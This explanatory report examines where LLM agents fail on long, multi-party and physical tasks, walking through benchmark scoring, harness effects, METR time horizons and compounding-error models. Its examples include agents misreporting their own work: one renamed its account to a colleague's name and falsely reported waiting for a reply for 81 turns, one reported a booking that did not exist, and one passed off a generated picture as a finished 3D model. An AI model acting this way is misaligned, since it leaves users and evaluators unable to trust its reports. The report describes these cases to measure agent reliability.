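# Limits of LLM agents on long, multi-party and physical tasks, and the decisions that need human experts

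## LLM agents and the kinds of evidence about them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result comes back as new input for the next choice, until the model stops. Agents repair software, search the web, fill in forms and operate office programs. They can finish many well-defined computer tasks that take a skilled person hours, but they still often fail on long connected workflows, on work that several people or organisations share, and on tasks with physical objects. This mixed record raises the question of which decisions should stay with qualified humans, a question most pressing in medicine, law and compliance.

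*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the design of LLM agents to work from 2023. Toolformer showed that a language model could learn when to call a calculator or a search engine, and ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations. Most agents still use some version of ReAct's loop.

### One expense claim, from instruction to submission

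A task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's benchmark of 108 desktop workflows, illustrates the loop. A user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for the registration fee, flights and hotels. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the rules are in a policy document already open on the screen. The claim goes into ExpenseFlow, a reimbursement website. The researchers host working copies of these sites, so no real money moves.

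The instruction reaches the model through the harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its state. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the work is divided between the two in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of the computer, the user's request and a list of tools, which are actions the harness can perform for the model, such as running a command or searching the web. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for one of those actions. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

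The agent's first observation in the expense claim was a screenshot of the policy document and the browser tabs. The agent planned to start with the policy, and by step 9 it had scrolled to the account codes that the form requires, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then opened the inbox. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent had to choose among several plausible numbers. The form also required an employee number and a cost centre, which were not in the instruction or any email. The agent found both in an old expense report at step 139. At step 249 it filtered the bank account for travel charges to compare them with the receipts, and at step 274 it wrote a short program to assemble three attachments. It filled in the claim's header at step 290 and pressed submit at step 492.

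A model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so an agent can use an account code from step 9 at step 290 only if the code is still in the model's input or the agent retrieves it again. Bolin explains that the Codex harness sends the accumulated history with every request, and this history serves as the agent's working memory. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text that one call can hold, including output, so the history cannot grow indefinitely. When it passes a set threshold, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. If the shorter version omits the account code, the agent has to look it up again or guess.

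The loop ends when the model sends the user a message instead of making another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit (500 steps in the longest runs of this benchmark). Neither condition tests whether the work is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the trajectory, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent can report a flight as booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the expense task, the agent did submit the claim under a valid report number, but the claim had discrepancies in the location for the daily allowance and lacked a few image attachments, and the run scored 0.76 out of 1.

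### Three kinds of hard task

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a task *long-horizon* when its outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. The expense claim qualifies because a misread code at step 9 would spoil a form 281 steps later, possibly with no sign of the mistake in between. Its 493 steps alone would not make it long-horizon. Renaming five hundred files by one rule takes many steps but almost no memory. Step counts also depend on how well the agent performs, since repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

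In a *multi-party task*, several agents or people hold different information, roles or interests. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory, sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It could not have worked out the answer alone, because someone else held it. Such tasks are harder when interests diverge. An agent works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, while a supplier or an opposing party works for somebody else, so the agent has to judge which answers to believe and how much to disclose.

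Mistakes in *physical tasks* are often harder to undo than mistakes in office work. A harness can often restore a deleted file, but there is no saved copy of a laboratory bench. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents take measurements at mechanics, optics, circuit and chemistry benches. Some runs produced an accurate result but still failed because the agent had knocked a part over or put it back in the wrong place. Some office actions, such as making a payment or sending an email, are also hard to reverse, and Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's own state does not undo these outside effects.

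*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) reports a trial in Cairo that combined all of these difficulties. The model GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers by chat over five shifts in October 2026. The goal was to produce as many USB desk lamps as possible on a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds, but only two were ever finished. Local supply explains part of the shortfall, since in 12 of 19 cases a shop lacked the item, had the wrong kind or had too few. Ahmed and Khalil attribute more of it to the model's decisions. It bought one phone stand from a shop that had five, although each lamp of that design needed one, and it sent parts for six more lamps to a technician 75 minutes away. The workers had little trouble handling the parts, and could assemble a lamp within ten minutes once a stand and a wired light were in the same place.

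### Advising, preparing and acting alone

The damage a mistake does depends partly on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. An agent that *advises* would tell the employee which costs the policy covers and leave them to fill in the form. One that *prepares a decision for approval* would fill in the form and wait for the employee to check it. One that *acts alone* would fill in the form and submit it without that check.

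The benchmark's agent submitted the claim itself, so it acted alone on the employee's behalf. One of its last steps was to select an approver in ExpenseFlow, so it only prepared the employer's decision on the claim. The level of delegation therefore applies to a particular decision rather than to the agent as a whole. The approver's check counts as human review if the approver has the power to change or refuse the claim. A decision is reserved when law, professional rules or policy require a qualified human to make it, as with a court filing that a lawyer must sign.

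Finer scales exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) follows them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. For LLM agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the user's role:

- an operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help;
- a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent;
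- a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads;
- an approver gives a green light in specified risky situations;
- an observer can only monitor.

This matches the simpler scheme only roughly. An approver in this sense sees only the risky cases, so the agent acts alone on the rest.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can require a strong model to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. If they are right, a high test score is not enough to decide how much to delegate, and a model with a low score may still be suitable for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch.

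### Binary completion and partial score

The claim's 0.76 can pass for a good result or for a failure, and researchers report two figures for that reason. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) states both exactly. Binary completion counts a task only if its final score is 1, and the partial score is the average over all tasks. With $N$ tasks and a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 on each,

$$\text{binary} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i = 1}{N}, \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

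Ten claims like the one above would give a partial score of 76% and a binary completion rate of zero. *OSWorld 2.0* scores each task using an average of 27 checkpoints on the computer's final state. Partial scores and completion rates can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%).

Binary completion is usually closer to what a user needs, since a claim with a wrong entry may be returned or paid at the wrong amount. It is also more exposed to grading faults. In another task of the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 detected that a certificate fell short of the required sum, asked the user about it, checked the corrected certificate and submitted the application. It still lost marks because the evaluator normalised the answer incorrectly.

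### Why a failure rate needs a model, a harness and a date

According to Anthropic, a test of "an agent" measures the harness and the model together. Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and, unlike earlier comparisons, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning with the same harness. A few pairings of model and harness were exceptions. For example, the OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival harness by 14 points with another.

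These findings are compatible because the drop from 68% to 34% is between SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, and a generalist harness, whereas Liu and Han compared harnesses that all suit the work. The effect of the harness also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, and finds values from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing research results, with wide margins of error. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which ran four models in two harnesses on scientific workflows, concludes that a score has no clear meaning unless the harness is named. Grading can also change a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on one benchmark after researchers corrected the grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

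The date of a result matters because leading scores are soon surpassed. In June 2026 the best binary completion rate in *OSWorld 2.0* was 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. By August *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% for a different model. The statement that agents fail four in five of these tasks is therefore incomplete unless it specifies Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort, with several tool calls per step and a limit of 500 steps, in June 2026.

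### What each kind of evidence can show

Some claims about agents rest on calculation. The chance of finishing a long task without a mistake can be calculated from an error rate per step, but the calculation cannot show whether real errors behave as the formula assumes. Controlled tests give every agent the same tasks and starting state, which makes scores comparable. Anthropic warns that they can also create false confidence if the tasks do not resemble real use. Tests with several parties often have a further weakness because a language model plays the user or the counterpart.

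Reading failed runs can show which step introduced the error. This is useful because some failures are silent, a term that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses for an unsuccessful run whose last step was correct. Reading only failed runs cannot give a failure rate, because it leaves out the successes, and it cannot prove that a proposed remedy would have worked. Whoever reads the runs may also make mistakes, including an LLM like the one Wang and colleagues used to annotate their 95 failed runs.

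Field trials put an agent among real shops, customers or colleagues and reveal obstacles that test designers did not foresee, but a single trial cannot separate skill from luck. To address this, Ahmed and Khalil used transcripts of the first two Cairo shifts to build a simulation that could be run repeatedly. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamps per simulated trial without a hint, and 9.2 with a one-page hint on where to buy parts and who could wire them. The difference suggests that much of the difficulty lay in not knowing the city and how to organise the work there. However, another language model played the workers and the shops, and its errors could not be measured in situations that the real workers had never met.

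Randomised clinical trials assign doctors or patients to use a system or go without it, then compare the results. They give the best evidence of cause and effect, but newer models have often replaced the one tested by the time the trial is published. Court records document errors that reached a judge and the penalties that followed, but they cannot give an error rate because nobody counts the filings with unnoticed errors. In other experiments, reviewers check AI output containing known errors, and researchers count how many they catch. These experiments can show whether human review works under test conditions, but not how carefully the same people check their fiftieth case on an ordinary working day.

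## How small error rates add up over a long task

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, that a mistake on one step has no effect on the others, and that any mistake spoils the whole task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Over 500 steps, the limit in the longest OSWorld 2.0 runs, those rates drop to 0.7% and 61%.

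When the error rate $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is small, $p^n$ is close to $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so the chance of success depends on the error rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent can finish at a given success rate. To have an even chance of finishing 500 steps, an agent needs an error rate of about one in 720 steps, and a 99% chance requires about one in 50,000.

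The formula can also be solved for the per-step success rate, $p = P^{1/n}$. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks in June 2026. That would imply 99.7% success per step if every task took 493 steps, like the expense claim, or 98.4% if every task took 100. An agent could therefore be right at nearly every step and still fail four tasks in five. Neither per-step percentage was measured, though. A task would also count as failed if the agent misread the instruction at the start and then carried out every later step perfectly.

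### METR's time horizons

Steps are an awkward measure of task length, because one harness may split the same work into more steps than another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead uses the time a human expert needs to complete the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and the agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

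METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the curve is

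$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Horizons rose quickly in 2025 and 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes that winter. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, though neither model had changed. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put at about 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

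That addition came with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing suite. To locate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails, and Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest. METR published an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer tasks and some with less clearly defined goals. The hours given above all come from the earlier suites.

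Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's trend is more reliable than any single horizon value. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted task difficulty for AI and found that it hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

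METR measures horizons on self-contained tasks that a program can grade, and its human testers know as little about the surrounding project as a new hire would. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do the work that someone who knows the job does in a day.

### A constant chance of failure

A 50% horizon is of little help to someone who needs a task done correctly 99 times in 100. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to get from one to the other. He applied the compounding formula to human time. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by how long a human would need, then

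$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate $q$ follows directly:

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

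Ord expected this pattern because a long task is a chain of subtasks that all have to succeed. His curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He presented the pattern as a rough regularity in one set of tasks and left open whether it held elsewhere.

Measured 80% horizons tend to be shorter than a constant failure rate would imply. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, reports that it is four to six times shorter. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure is 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting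 nearly five hours*.

The disagreement grows at higher success rates. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's curve, extended from the same two published points, gives about 7 seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The 14-minute estimate for a 16-hour model therefore depends on the curve Ord chose, and no test has confirmed it.

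Assuming a constant error rate underestimates how often agents succeed on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant error rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and the tasks in the two groups may differ in more than length.

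In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao disputes that conclusion too.

### Why the simple formulas fail

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Averaging over easy and hard tasks changes the shape of the success curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, and its failure rate on each task stays constant. Overall, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21 instead of the 0.32 that a single constant failure rate would give. It succeeds at 38% of four-hour tasks and 29%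 of eight-hour tasks, so its failure rate appears to fall with length. This happens because by four hours the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves more generally that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is consistent with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. For Opus 4.5, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.09, well below that threshold.

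Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. This holds however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent is more likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task than once on a two-hour task, the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

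Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five leading models in the older data, the results pointed to a rising rate. The evidence was weaker in the newer data, where three of the five leading models that Zhao could test on runs from separate batches showed a rising rate, and none of ten models did when the analysis kept only tasks that METR had timed with human testers. The test also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which METR's data cannot confirm. Difficulty for an agent might grow faster than the time a human needs. Zhao proposes addressing this by running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

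Errors may also cluster. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, observe that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Clustering affects how many runs the same number of wrong steps will ruin. If errors are independent and average one per hundred steps, 37% of 100-step runs have no errors. If the same errors come in bursts of ten, a burst begins only about once in a thousand steps, and about 90% of runs have no errors. The error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks an agent will finish.

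Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent with 99% per-step accuracy that repairs nine in ten of its errors completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, the same as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and judged that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than earlier ones, which tended to repeat actions that did not work. Repair helps only if the agent notices the error in time. In the expense claim, a wrong account code could go unnoticed until the approver read the form.

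### Succeeding every time

A user cannot infer from an agent's average success rate whether it will succeed again on a task it has completed once. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that an agent has an even chance of success on each task. A user who repeats one kind of job will learn more from trying the agent on that job than from the average.

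Researchers measure this consistency with *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs of the same task. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, pass^k would be the single-run success rate raised to the power $k$. Khanal and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 61% of single runs on the simulated retail tasks in the τ-bench benchmark and passed all eight runs on 25% of tasks. Independent runs on equally hard tasks would have given 2%. The gap means that the successes were concentrated on certain tasks. A company that saw only the single-run score would still have overestimated how often the agent could repeat a job without a failure.

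Khanal and colleagues then examined how consistency changes with task length. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by the estimated time a human would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-source models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs by April 2026.

Task length mattered far more in some kinds of work than in others. The average partial score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The longest software tasks included moving a program to a new version of its programming language, and the longest document tasks included merging five technical specifications into one. The time a task takes a human evidently does not capture what makes it hard for an agent,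 and a single decay rate for all office work would be wrong for at least one of these fields.

Some models moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks, so a buyer who tests models only on short tasks can choose the wrong one for long tasks. The stronger models' results also varied more on long tasks than on short ones. This is partly arithmetic, since a weak model that fails nearly every long task has very consistent results.

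Khanal and colleagues also counted what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious plans. The detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five steps. It would miss an agent that repeated a single tool call indefinitely, and it might flag one that had sensibly changed its approach, so the 19% is only a rough measure. One of the two harnesses gave the agent a memory of earlier events in the run, which could plausibly make up for lost information. The memory did not improve any of the ten models' long-task scores, and it lowered some.

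## Controlled tests of long computer work

The original OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that take a person a median of about two minutes, is nearly too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on its verified version. In *OSWorld 2.0* the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and the same model completed only 20.6% of tasks in June 2026. The longer tasks could explain the drop, although another large benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, has found no decline in success as projects get longer.

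### How OSWorld 2.0 works

Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the 108 workflows after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. They rejected tasks that were long only because they repeated an operation, since the difficulty had to come from steps that depend on one another. Two other people then worked through each task to confirm it could be solved, and several agents attempted it to expose loopholes in the scoring. About 70% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour, and most involve at least two applications.

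Some tasks change while the agent is working. In one purchase-order workflow, a manager posts budget rules in a team chat at the start. Later messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will fill in the form incorrectly, even if it carries out its original plan perfectly.

The agent can also question a user simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers only from facts the researchers supplied for that task. Human checkers judged its answers reasonable in every case they tested. But only six of the 108 tasks require the agent to ask for help, and only ten change during the run, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well an agent asks for help or adapts to changes.

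The conference expense claim described earlier combines several of these demands. The agent has to gather evidence from several applications, notice an email that arrives during the work, and consult the user when the evidence is inconsistent. The researchers attribute errors like those in the submitted claim to agents tracking the state of a task only in compressed reasoning, which can lose early details.

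### Unfinished work and little repair

Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and scored lower on both measures. Opus 4.8's completion rate and partial score imply that it averaged about 43% on the tasks it did not finish, so it was typically far from completing them.

The researchers also measured how agents divided their effort. Reading the screen, working out how tools behave and extracting information took up the largest shares. Recovering from errors and repairing them together took less than 7% for every model. This low share is unlikely to mean that the agents made few mistakes or fixed them with little effort, because in at least 75% of each model's runs the agent stopped with important work undone or the result insufficiently checked. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, including those for its own runs, and people then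 verified them.

### Why 72.6% does not follow 20.6%

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a third-party list of results, the 72.6% is a partial score, so the matching figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. The results therefore don't show that agents went from finishing a fifth of these tasks to finishing nearly three quarters.

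Even those two numbers come from different tests. Opus 4.8 ran on all 108 tasks in the June release, while Astra ran on an offline subset of the August release. OpenAI also reported Astra's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. The benchmark's developers warn against comparing scores across releases because corrections to tasks and websites can change the results.

| System | Binary completion | Partial score | Conditions |
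|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, run by the benchmark's developers |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline subset, run by OpenAI |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Run by Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with modified tasks and grading, run by Anthropic |

A partial score cannot be converted into a completion rate. For example, Fable 5.1 leads Sai by 5 points on partial score but by 13 points on completion. The later figures make substantial progress since June very likely, but they do not show how much of the increase came from better agents.

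Step limits also affect some models' scores more than others. Opus 4.7, making one tool call per step, completed 13.9% of tasks with a limit of 500 steps. Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark, also lists a 4.6% result for Opus 4.7 on its *Computer Use* leaderboard, probably from runs with a much lower limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13% in both sets of results, which suggests extra steps would not have helped it.

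### Freelance projects and human judges

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid work that freelancers had already completed. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Each project has a client's brief, input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the agent must redesign an engagement ring around a different stone and deliver a 3D model with realistic images. In another, it must turn a voice recording into a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

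The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reports that when the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%.

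Other reports of the same update, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. A score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects, but no whole number of successes out of 240 rounds to 16.1%, so the higher figure may leave out a few projects. The difference is small compared with the sampling error, since 38 successes in 240 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 12% to 21%.

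Better models account for only part of the increase since October. The newer agents also worked in stronger harnesses, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety gives no result for an older model under these conditions, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the model and the setup. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of a difference between models, though Fable 5 had $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. Fable 5 costs more to use, and the researchers set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them.

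Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the researchers tried to automate it. They had an AI agent open both versions of a project and judge whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted the agent's threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier models was close to the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tested it on two models they had not used to set the threshold. The agent overstated the success of both. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that people accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the 8.33% that people accepted.

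For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom design, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Noticing this requires opening the 3D model in design software and inspecting it, which is the kind of work agents are still poor at. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it remains useful for tracking relative progress. But a threshold that matched human judgement for older models failed when better models produced work that merely looked more professional.

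OSWorld 2.0 is less exposed to this problem. Programs check most of the final state, and model-based judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. Those judgements are also narrower, because each is a yes-or-no answer about specific properties rather than a verdict on the whole piece of work. The chosen judge model agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the checkpoints tested.

### Does length make a task harder?

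Completion rates in OSWorld 2.0 fall steeply as the estimated human time increases.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

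An agent with a true completion rate of 10% would fail all 17 of the longest tasks about one time in six, so the zeros are only limited evidence that agents can't do such tasks. The breakdown also omits Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the main results. Still, GPT-5.5 completed about 20% of the tasks under 137 minutes and less than 3% of the longer ones, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

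On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate is flat or slightly higher on projects that took the professional longer. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejects time-horizon analysis for this benchmark. It points out that agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

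The step limit probably does not explain the decline in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 also completed none of the longest tasks, but reviewers judged that running out of steps or time had substantially limited it in only one of its 108 runs.

Scoring may explain part of the conflict. When only full completion counts, a longer task may offer more ways to fail, whereas evaluators of freelance work give one overall verdict and can overlook a small flaw. But all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain why longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 look harder even with partial credit. The researchers averaged partial scores over five models and called a task hard for agents if the average was below 0.3. By that measure, 44% of tasks that take people less than half an hour were hard, compared with 57% of those that take up to two hours and 76% of those that take longer.

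The two benchmarks also measure length differently. OSWorld 2.0 uses time ranges estimated by two annotators, who may have assigned longer times to tasks that looked complicated. The Remote Labor Index uses the hours freelancers spent, but one freelancer may work twice as fast as another, which would make any real link between length and success look weaker. Their task lengths overlap only partly, since the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks take about six hours, while the freelance projects average more than 25.

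The mix of work is probably the most important difference. Suppose agents succeed on 4% of five-hour music jobs and 2% of ten-hour ones, and on 30% of twenty-hour web jobs and 15% of forty-hour ones. In both fields, doubling the length halves the success rate. Yet when the fields are combined, agents tend to succeed more often on longer jobs, because the web jobs are both longer and easier for them. The Remote Labor Index combines 23 fields, so a decline of this kind could be missing from its overall results. This is plausible because scores in Khanal and colleagues' tests fell sharply with length in software engineering but hardly at all in document processing.

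The kind of work that takes up the time may matter as much as the field. OSWorld 2.0 includes only tasks whose steps depend on one another, so longer tasks usually require the agent to carry forward more information. By contrast, a freelancer may spend ten hours drawing or polishing an image when an agent can generate a comparable one in a single step. If this is right, human time predicts failure better when it reflects the number of dependencies than when it reflects manual effort. Neither benchmark has tested this directly. A good test would compare long and short projects within the same field and count the dependencies separately from the hours.

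### Work under a fixed time limit

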